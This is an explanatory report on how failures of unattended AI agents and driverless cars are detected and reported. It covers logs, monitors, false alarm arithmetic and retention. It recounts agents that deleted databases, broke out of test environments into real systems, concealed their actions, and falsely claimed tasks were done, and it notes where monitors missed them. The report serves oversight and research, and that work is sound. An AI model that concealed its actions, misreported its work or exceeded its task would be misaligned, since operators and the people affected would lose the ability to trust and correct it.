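# Detecting and reporting AI failures that no human user witnesses

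## What an unwitnessed failure is and why reporting misses it

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files, spending money and sending messages. Both AI agents and driverless cars now work for long stretches with nobody watching, and both sometimes fail. Most public knowledge of AI failures comes from people who saw one and told a company, a journalist or a regulator. When nobody saw the failure, that knowledge has to come from the system's own records or from people who find the damage later.

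One small overnight case has most of the important features of an unwitnessed failure. *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a scheduled job that starts AI coding assistants between two and five in the morning, uploads their work and writes a report. The assistant's program file had moved the day before, so every launch failed within a second. Because the job checked only once a minute whether an assistant was still running, it logged each failed launch as a one-minute run. A test then wrongly indicated that finished work was waiting to be uploaded, and the upload failed. This happened twelve times. The morning report was headlined "A quiet night" and contained twelve requests to upload the work by hand, although there was no work to upload. Twelve genuine runs had produced the same message two nights earlier, and Yuvanelis had not questioned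 it.

The harm was slight (two projects lost a night's work), and the fault lay in the script around the assistants rather than in the model. The same pattern can do far more harm. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An agent reconciling a financial-services company's ledger hit one corrupted value, went into a loop, and made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour. It ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions before anyone noticed.

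Both are *unwitnessed failures*, meaning failures of an AI system that no human user sees when they happen, though a bystander, a victim or a log may register them. Both arose in *unattended operation*, where an AI system runs with no person following its actions as they occur. The *operator* is the organisation (in the overnight case, the individual) that runs the system, as distinct from the developer who built it and any user who gives it tasks. *Exposure* is the amount of activity in which failures could occur, such as miles driven or tasks run. A count of failures means little without the exposure. On Yuvanelis's bad night the exposure was twelve sessions and all twelve failed, whereas twelve failures in twelve thousand sessions would be a much lower failure rate.

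### Who is there to notice

Sometimes a user witnesses the failure. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder was monitoring the agent at the time, according to ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute. He could not stop it, but he knew at once what had happened and which product had done it, and he could question the agent afterwards. The case was soon public. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 27 April.

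In other cases the only people present are bystanders or victims. After the PocketOS deletion, according to Pignati's *The 9-Second Post-Mortem*, customers arrived at the rental counter to find no booking, no payment record and no car. They could complain about a lost booking, but nothing at the counter linked it to an AI agent at the rental firm's software supplier. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a larger example. An Amazon agent with an engineer's elevated access took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, and the people it cut off had never dealt with the agent.

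Even insiders can disagree about whether an AI system was involved in a failure, which leaves outsiders little chance of knowing. In October 2026, a finished season of a Swedish television show disappeared from a production server weeks before broadcast. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, published by Tom's Hardware, cites newspaper sources who blamed an AI agent with access to the server. The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor".

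Sometimes nobody is present, as in Yuvanelis's case. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, includes a typical example: a scheduler starts an agent at a fixed time to write a nightly digest of a project, with limits set in advance because there may be no one to answer its questions or approve its actions. If that agent leaves an item out of the digest, no reader has a reason to complain. Billing alerts are one of the few signs of trouble that reach an operator who isn't looking for them, but they arrive roughly a day after the spending, according to InfoQ (2026). An agent can do real damage in that time. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent scanning a hobbyist network ran up $6,531.30 in 24 hours in May 2026.

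People report an AI failure only if they notice its effect, connect it to an AI system, know whom to tell and think it worth the trouble. A user who is present usually meets all of these conditions. Victims notice the effect but often cannot connect it to an AI system, so their complaints are filed under lost bookings or service outages. When nobody is present to notice the effect, nobody complains. Complaints may therefore fall as operators leave more work unattended, even while failures rise.

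The public record does little to help correct for this. Wang and colleagues wanted to sort their incidents by finer properties, such as background execution, but found that reports rarely document these consistently enough to allow it.

### The reporting chain

A failure must pass through a series of steps, called the *reporting chain*, before it enters a public count. The table follows 1,000 reportable failures through the chain. The shares are invented for illustration, and each applies only to the failures that passed the previous step.

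| Step | What has to happen | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A usable record of the failure exists | 80% | 800 |
| Detected | A person or a monitoring program finds the failure in the record | 50% | 400 |
| Recognised as reportable | Someone at the operator sees that a reporting rule covers it | 70% | 280 |
| Reported | The operator files a report | 90% | 252 |
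| Published | The recipient makes the report public | 100% | 252 |

The *reporting rate*, the share of all reportable failures that the operator in fact reported, is the product of the first four shares:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252, or 25.2%.

Underreporting is the shortfall from 100%, here 74.8%. No single step looks scandalous, yet three failures in four disappear.

Real cases have failed at each of these points. Yuvanelis's original output file is gone, and the error message survives only because a diagnosis written that evening quoted it. Records can also exist and be wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five unattended runs of a research agent. In three of them, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers relied on separate management records for their timings instead. Detection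 failed for Yuvanelis even with a record in plain view, since the false message had been there two nights before. The Swedish broadcaster's dispute concerns recognition, because an operator that attributes a deletion to human error sees no AI incident to report.

Because the shares multiply, improving the step with the smallest share can increase the total most. If the operator in the example filed every report it knew it owed, the total would rise only from 252 to 280. If it detected every recorded failure, the total would be 504. Raw counts can therefore mislead when used to compare companies. A second operator with the same 1,000 failures but a detection share of 90% would file about 454 reports, and would look nearly twice as dangerous because it detected more of its failures. Estimating the 1,000 failures from the 252 reports requires an estimate of the shares, for instance from overlapping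 lists of incidents or from failures planted on purpose.

Complaints can also alert the operator to failures that its log review missed. In the example, log review finds 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of failures. If people complain about a share *w* of failures, independently of whether log review finds them, the operator learns of a share 1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − *w*). If *w* is 60% with a user present, 10% with only victims present and zero with nobody present, the operator learns of 76%, 46% and 40% of failures. With the later steps unchanged, it files about 479, 290 and 252 reports. Real complaints probably add less, because people tend to complain about conspicuous failures that log review would find anyway.

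### How much agent work nobody follows

None of the 2026 measurements counts unattended work directly. The broadest, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by customers' agents. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of them, and the other 27% had no visible human. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and the company cannot see whether customers review the results later, so 27% may overstate the share of unattended work. It may also understate it, because a person who is in the loop "in some way" may not be following the work.

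Figures from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that many users do not follow each step. In the February data, newer users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. That is a fair reading for short turns, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but it is less convincing for the longest ones. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

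By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users who did get prompts approved 97% of them. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern harmless commands, but suspects that many users approve by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue and add that agents produce material faster than people can meaningfully review it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent has more autonomy than its configuration implies when approvals are a formality. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans have by default sent each action to an automated check instead of a person.

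*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports how long OpenAI's Codex agent ran for the company's own employees. The median employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, which is more than one person can follow. OpenAI is not a typical workplace, and about two thirds of outside users never ran two tasks at once in the week studied. But the measure also excludes runs that no person interacts with, such as those a batch script starts, so it misses the clearest cases of unattended operation. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

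Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on a software vendor's telemetry (data that a program sends automatically to its maker or operator), found low human supervision in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, against 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a turn ends when a person steps in, so long turns are ones that people mostly left alone. The longest run is in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), which describes a system for machine-learning experiments that ran for more than 30 days while a person gave it directions about once every three to five days.

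A reasonable rough estimate is that a quarter of agent actions at one large provider in early 2026 had no visible human involved. That share has probably grown since, and the total amount of unattended work certainly has. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June, so even a constant share would mean several times as much unattended work.

### Why driverless cars are the best-documented case

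SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does all the driving, and at level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. *Level 2 driver assistance* handles both, but a human driver must supervise throughout. From level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task while engaged and is called an *automated driving system*. At level 3 a human must take over on request. At level 4 the system needs no human within set conditions, such as a mapped city area, and at level 5 it would need none anywhere. The robotaxis now on public roads are level 4, and when one drives empty to its next passenger, no user is aboard to see it fail.

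These cars are the best-documented case partly because a US order has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The other reason is that a crash causes physical damage at a particular place and time, and usually gives the person harmed a reason to find out whose car it was. The car has a company's name on it, and police and insurers may open their own files. Somebody outside the company therefore knows about most crashes, though there are exceptions, such as when a car clips a parked bicycle at night and drives on.

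A wrong entry in a database may have no witness to report it. It looks like every other entry, and other programs can copy it for months before anyone relies on it and is harmed as a result. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deleting or overwriting data among the irreversible actions an agent can take, so by the time someone discovers the error, it may be too late to repair.

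Exposure is also harder to measure for software agents than for cars, where it can be measured in miles. Possible units for agents include sessions, turns, tool calls and hours, but even a developer may be unable to count some of these. For example, Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of its customers' separate requests belong to the same run of an agent.

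## Finding failures in logs and sensor records

To find a failure that nobody saw, an operator needs a record that contains some trace of it and a way to pick that trace out from a large amount of ordinary activity. Cars and software agents leave very different records, so the gaps in those records also differ.

### What cars record

Most new cars have an event data recorder, a small memory usually housed in the unit that controls the air bags. When sensors detect an abrupt enough change in the car's speed, the unit saves speed, braking and other data from the preceding seconds. US rules set the trigger at a change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If an air bag deploys, the recorder locks the data so that later events cannot overwrite it.

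This speed-change trigger catches collisions with heavy objects but misses many collisions with people. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 30 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian, and the two move on together. By conservation of momentum, the car's new speed is 30 × 2,000 / 2,075, or about 28.9 km/h. The car slows by roughly 1.1 km/h, far below the trigger's threshold, although the pedestrian may be seriously injured.

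Driverless cars also carry cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and these can detect a pedestrian even if the car doesn't slow down. They produce more data than an operator can cheaply transmit or store, so operators generally keep what was recorded around a trigger, such as hard braking, and discard much of the rest. Telemetry is smaller and easier to keep, but it mostly describes the car rather than its surroundings. If a car cuts in front of a cyclist, who swerves and falls without touching it, the telemetry may show only a normal lane change. Video would show the fall if a camera covered that angle and somebody had a reason to save the footage. Some privately owned cars send their makers no crash telemetry, which is one of the gaps in the US crash data.

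### What software agents record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an activity log as a record of all an agent's inputs and outputs. The log includes the prompts (instructions from the developer and the user), the web pages and other material the agent read, the reasoning text it produced while deciding what to do, and its actions, which are mostly tool calls. The log does not always show what those calls did to a file or an account, so the operator often has to inspect the file or account to find out.

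| Record | What it can reveal | Failures that leave no trace in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other inputs | Vague, conflicting or malicious instructions | Anything the agent did wrong with good instructions |
| Reasoning text | False assumptions, a bad plan | Errors the model never put into words |
| Tool calls and their results | Commands sent, error messages returned | Side effects that the tool did not return to the agent |
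| Files and accounts, before and after | Unwanted changes and deletions | Leaks, because copying data out leaves the original unchanged |

Even a complete log can omit relevant information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log consists of screen snapshots, which may not show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They also caution that reasoning text does not always reflect the process that led to an action. Many operators don't have a complete log at all. Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records businesses need for monitoring.

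Some failures are recorded in the log but can't be recognized from it alone. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected 194 conversations with language models, along with users' notes on how things turned out, and found failures in 45. Researchers could recognize most of these only by reading the transcript alongside the user's note, because an answer can look plausible and still miss what the person needed. The study covered conversations rather than agent runs, but the problem should be worse when agents run unattended, because no user is there to write a note.

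### Methods of detection

The simplest method is a fixed trigger, which raises a flag when one measurement crosses a limit. For an agent, the measurement might be an error code, the money spent so far, or a public web address in a run that should have been offline. Triggers are predictable and take little compute, but they miss any failure that doesn't change the measurement. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) describes the typical case, in which an agent stops before the task is done, raises no error and answers fluently.

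A narrow check can outperform a more ambitious method on the failure it was designed to catch. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) examined 30 runs containing 11 failures that the researchers had not induced. In seven the agent silently gave up, and in three it made up a count. Statistical monitors that watched for unusual behaviour caught only one of the three fabrications, and in a comparison under matching conditions they flagged 36% of healthy runs. The researchers had more success with a rule that every sum of money the agent states must come from a tool result or from arithmetic on such results. It caught an invented figure they had inserted and flagged none of 25 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, that result is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 11%. The rule also has nothing to check in a run that stops early.

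Another approach is to compare what the agent says it did in its closing message with an independent reading of the database, file or machine, and list the mismatches. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of a retail agent that tells a customer their return request has been submitted when no return exists. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of test tasks involving personal apps, were of this kind. An operator who counts a run as successful because its log ends in "done" would miss all of these failures.

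The comparison often needs very little extra evidence. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents on robot tasks and gave a fresh AI judge only the final camera frames that the agent had already received. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 80.9% of Codex's. An operator can also require the check before the agent can finish. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) had agents design three-dimensional parts. In 22 of 156 attempts, the agent declared a part finished that looked valid but failed at least one check. When the agents had to measure the part first, this fell to 5 of 156. They also declared completion in about 81% of attempts rather than 98%, which left more work unfinished.

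Comparing a system's state before and after a run can miss damage if the check covers too little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) includes an IT-support task whose success check covered only the two database columns mentioned in the goal, so it missed any damage elsewhere. When the researchers compared the whole database before and after, they found damage in runs that a reader of the transcript would have scored as safe refusals. Damage behind an apparent refusal may be uncommon, since it occurred in only one of 21 damaging runs by three other models. Damage outside the columns mentioned in the goal is a more general concern. Comparing the whole database catches it, but a live database also changes for other reasons, so the operator has to work out which changes the agent made.

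A heartbeat is a short "still running" message that a program sends at fixed intervals. If several in a row fail to arrive, a second program raises an alarm. This catches crashes, frozen machines and cars that drop off the network, though tunnels and bad connections cause some false alarms. It does not catch an agent that is running but doing the wrong thing. The agent in Churchill's account that made 15,000 paid calls in an hour could have sent every heartbeat on time. A heartbeat also misses an agent that exits normally with the work half done, so an operator also needs to check that the expected output exists. Yuvanelis's overnight script checked whether each assistant was running but still logged twelve failed launches as real runs.

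A *monitor* is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads records of a system's behaviour and flags suspected failures. An AI monitor follows instructions about what to look for and gives each transcript a score or a flag. It can in principle catch failures that nobody wrote a rule for, but in practice its success depends heavily on those instructions. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent that their company had deployed with a built-in AI judge. People who read all the transcripts in one batch found nine recurring problems, two of which the judge had surfaced. In another batch of 100 rounds, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge scored only how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It had no category for most of the defects,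 such as losing track of the order.

AI monitors can misread evidence. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges on the AppWorld benchmark scored at most 0.54 at ranking failures above successes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success, even though some agents had only looked around and changed nothing.

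People can instead read a random sample of runs, which gives an unbiased estimate of how often reviewers would find a failure. Zhang and colleagues measured their AI judge against human review. A random sample can miss rare failures, however. If one run in 1,000 fails and a reviewer reads 1,000 runs chosen at random, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Reviewers can also be biased by the AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring on an AI's decision seen before making one's own. A reviewer should therefore judge a run before seeing the monitor's verdict, at least in the sample the operator uses to check the monitor.

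### Why most flags are false

Two numbers describe a monitor's accuracy. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures that it finds, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of faultless runs that it wrongly flags. Neither directly gives an operator what it most wants to know about a flag, which is the chance that the flag is real. That also depends on how common failures are. If *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

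share of flags that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 1,000,000 runs include 1,000 failures, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 900 of the failures. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 faultless runs, which is 9,990. Only about 8% of the 10,890 flags mark real failures.

In a test where one run in ten fails, 91% of the same monitor's flags would be real. Developers often test monitors on sets with many failures, so an operator can't assume the same share of flags will be correct in its own logs. For half the flags to be real at one failure per 1,000 runs, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. At the 36% measured for the statistical monitors above, it would raise around 360,000 false flags per million runs.

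The usual remedy is a second review stage. Suppose a slower, more thorough monitor examines each of the 10,890 flagged runs and keeps 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false flags. People then read the remaining runs, at an assumed ten minutes each.

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures that reach a person | 900 | 810 |
| False flags that reach a person | 9,990 | about 500 |
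| Share of flags that are real | 8% | 62% |
| Failures missed | 100 | 190 |
| Human reading time | 1,815 hours | about 218 hours |

The second stage saves about 1,600 hours but misses 90 failures, or one for every 18 hours saved. That is a good trade if the failures are clumsy replies to customers, but not if they are injuries. The second stage also requires running the careful monitor 10,890 times, though that is far less than running it on all million.

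The 5% in this example is probably optimistic if the second stage is a similar AI model reading the same transcript, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Checking different evidence, such as the state of the database, should help more than a second reading of the same text. Naagarajan and Streif draw a more modest conclusion from the same arithmetic, that where failures are rare, a monitor should rank runs for people to review and should not replace the review. The operator can then set the review hours in advance and use them on the most suspicious runs. In this example, reading 1,310 runs at random would find one or two failures, while reading the 1,310 that both stages flag would find 810.

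### What developers found in their own records

Anthropic published an unusually large log review in 2026, covering tests and training rather than customers' work. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, a model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the access open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

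No one witnessed these failures, the earliest of which dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its report had not detected the intrusion. The transcripts had contained the evidence all along, and Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day or so of starting to look.

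The July review missed an incident because the AI agent it used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while assembling material for an outside investigator, and found a fourth incident that had occurred in January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity.

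The first stage produced about 1.3 million flags for each of the seven serious runs among the 481 million. If the second stage had wrongly kept only one flag in 10,000, people would still have had about 920 transcripts to read. The count of four incidents is a minimum, because both stages can miss incidents and a search for internet access finds only failures that involve the internet.

Anthropic then tested which monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, built after the July discoveries to detect escapes from test environments, caught them reliably. The automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reads reasoning text after the fact would have missed the malicious package, because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that its surroundings were simulated. That miss is informative because these tests were easier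 than the real task, since the company already knew what had gone wrong.

Published figures from products in everyday use are on a much smaller scale. The clearest case is the food-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, which had a batch of 100 rounds with no flags. The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic searched for rare, dramatic events and could ignore everything else, whereas the food-ordering company counted ordinary defects, which were common.

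### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for its Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026. The document lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of models, 21 from Anthropic's public reports on its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI's documents happened in real use. Companies that took part in the assessment shared the last two anonymously.

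In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. In five, it acted in ways that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases if companies applied it.

That conclusion is encouraging about the quality of the records, but it doesn't give a detection rate. The catalogue includes only incidents that someone noticed, so it tends to contain the detectable ones. METR cautions that it relies mostly on public reporting and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. The count of 44 also doesn't show how often failures occur, because METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those it considered most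 interesting. The catalogue leaves out ordinary mistakes, which probably make up most unwitnessed failures.

A monitor can catch failures only in the runs it reviews. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time before July, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The paper does not give the sample size. A 1% random sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven serious runs. A correct flag also helps only if reviewers act on it. In Anthropic's separate checks for flawed training environments, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

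### What to keep for investigators, and for how long

Finding a failure is of limited use if the evidence needed to explain it is gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents keep complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. Each entry should include a time, a location, an identifier for the model or component, and anonymised identifiers for the user and session. For each tool, they recommend recording what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use (for example, the contents of a shopping basket). They also recommend that developers log changes between model versions and be able to give investigators access to the same version in the same environment, because some failures can be understood only by reproducing them.

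They suggest varying the retention period. The company would start with a default, extend it when an investigation begins, and store data longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things from a user's account. As an example of practice in 2025, they cite Anthropic's default of 30 days for customers' data, with up to two years for detected violations of its policies. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing.

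A failure can take much longer than 30 days to discover. Anthropic found its January incident in August and its April incidents in late July. It could find them because they happened in its own tests and it still had the transcripts. Under a 30-day limit, those transcripts would have been deleted months earlier.

The main objection to longer retention is privacy. Agents' logs contain emails, medical questions and bank details, and saving a copy of a customer database before and after each run doubles the personal data that someone could steal. Cars film people in the street without their consent. Ezell and colleagues accept that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements will prevent some companies from keeping or sharing certain logs. They add that unclear liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all.

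Part of this conflict is avoidable. Incident reports can contain redacted logs, while the company keeps the full version for investigators to request. An operator can store a digital fingerprint of each database record instead of a copy, which shows whether the record changed without revealing its contents, but not whether the change was wrong. Automated review also reduces how many transcripts people read, to about 1,310 out of a million in the two-stage example. But where a customer has a legitimate reason to insist that nothing is stored, investigators will sometimes have no records to examine. Ezell and colleagues propose restricting who qualifies for no-storage agreements, which only partly solves this problem.

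### Cost, and when to monitor in real time

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes too costly to be practical. In their example, a bank uses agents to sign up new clients, and the data sit with several companies that do not share them. They add that human attention is limited, citing a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day. They recommend that companies record less detail and concentrate monitoring where the stakes are highest.

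This conflicts with the advice of Ezell and colleagues to keep everything by default. A sensible compromise is to keep full logs briefly and a thin record for much longer, perhaps listing the tools called, the addresses contacted and the data accessed. The thin record would not explain a failure, but it could be enough to find one, given that the first stage of Anthropic's search looked only for signs of internet access. Srikumar and Nguyen also point to network security, where companies cut costs by logging perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Such sampling works for measuring traffic but is a poor model for finding rare failures, since a one-in-1,000 sample of runs misses 99.9% of failures that occur only once.

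Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations originally added 23% to computing costs. The company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier check on the small share that the light one flagged. An added cost of 1% is a weak reason for a large provider to leave most traffic unchecked. Most smaller operators would first have to build or buy such a system.

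Real-time detection is harder than searching old logs because the monitor has to flag a failure before the agent's next action, and a false alarm interrupts useful work. Partnership on AI proposes three criteria for when it is warranted. The first is the stakes, which are high when an agent handles sensitive data or affects someone's health and low when it schedules meetings. The second is whether anyone can reverse the action. The third is what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and retains memory from earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed sequence of steps.

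By these criteria, a morning check is soon enough for an agent that writes a nightly project digest. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, a review the next day would have recorded the failure but come too late to prevent it. For counting failures, late detection is almost as good as immediate detection if the logs still exist, so an operator that can't afford real-time monitoring has no similar excuse for never reviewing its logs.

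Some critics would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone predicted. Anthropic's incidents support both positions. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended, but everyone involved thought it was isolated. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that took an hour to raise the alarm could have given someone time to step in.

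## Systems that report their own failures

Monitoring only works if somebody decides to look. A system that reports its own failures would remove that condition. One reason to build one is that only the system itself is present at every failure. It may also have information that nobody else has, such as the reasoning behind an action or sensor readings that it will soon overwrite.

A *self-report* is a system's account of its own failure, and it can take three forms. An *automatic signal* goes out when a measurement crosses a fixed limit, as when a car notifies its operator of a crash. A *status claim* is an agent's statement of how its task ended. An *admission* is a model's statement that it broke an instruction or made an error. Automatic signals miss failures that don't push a measurement past its limit. Status claims and admissions require the system to judge its own work, which current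 systems do unevenly.

### False claims of completion

Agents that fail at a task usually report that they finished it. *CURA* (2026) tested a computer-use agent on 361 tasks, and the agent failed 71. It claimed to have completed 64 of those, ran out of steps on six and hit a content filter on one. The agent also had a check that was supposed to refuse impossible tasks before starting. The check caught 20 of 27, and the agent reported the other seven as complete.

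*CodeActionBench* (2026) has agents write code to control robots and report their results more explicitly. The agent is supposed to end each attempt by filling in a field for success or failure, without seeing the output of the program that checks the result. False claims were much rarer there.

| Test | Agents | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| *CURA* | One computer-use agent | 90% |
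| *RUIBench* | Claude Code | 82.1% |
| *RUIBench* | Codex | 70.9% |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | Agents on AppWorld that signal completion | 75.8% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Three robot-control agents | 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% |

The explicit field may have helped, but the tasks and models also differ, and many of the robot runs ended with no claim. Across the three agents, 99 of 225 attempts failed. The agents admitted 40 of those failures, claimed success in 27 and made no claim in 32. In the 126 attempts that succeeded, the agents falsely admitted failure at most six times. A claim of success was therefore false 18% of the time (27 of 147), while a claim of failure was false at most 13% of the time (6 of 46). The larger problem for an operator is that the agents admitted only 40% of their failures.

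*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that the rate of false claims ranged from 13% to 89% across models within each benchmark. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration.

Many false claims come from shallow checking. According to *DevicesWorld* (2026), which gives agents tasks spread over several devices, agents often confirm that a file exists or that a command returned without error, but don't open the file to check that its contents are right. They also drop parts of the task during long runs and then report on what remains. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims, and Codex 92.1%, without looking at the scene again.

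Telling the agent about its errors helps only a little. In *RUIBench*, the share of failed runs that ended with the agent claiming completion fell from 87.5% to 81.2% when the interface reported each failed action. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but didn't raise the success rate. A task can also fail without any failed action, as when a robot carries out every movement correctly but leaves the cup in the wrong place.

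An agent can also ignore an error message. *HINTBench* (2026) includes a constructed example in which an agent tries to email a meeting agenda, the mail server times out, and the agent tells the user that the email went out. The user then has no reason to try again.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that makes a false claim has misjudged the situation. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which studied models that control a body in a physical setting, found many success reports from agents that had made no progress. Those agents may have believed the report or used it as the default way to exit. Some models succeeded without reporting it. One reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them, so an operator can't assume that a missing "done" means failure.

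### Training models to admit failures

Ordinary training can reward a model for not reporting its failures. Suppose a grader gives one point to answers that look right, gives none to admitted failures, and misses 80% of bad answers. When the model fails, staying silent earns it 0.8 points on average. A bonus for admitting failure would have to exceed 0.8 points to make admission score higher, but then failing and admitting it would earn almost as much as succeeding.

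OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes rewarding a model's report separately from its answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or hard judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. Scoring the confession doesn't require establishing whether the answer actually broke a rule.

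OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke scheming, cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not of failures, so the share of failures that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

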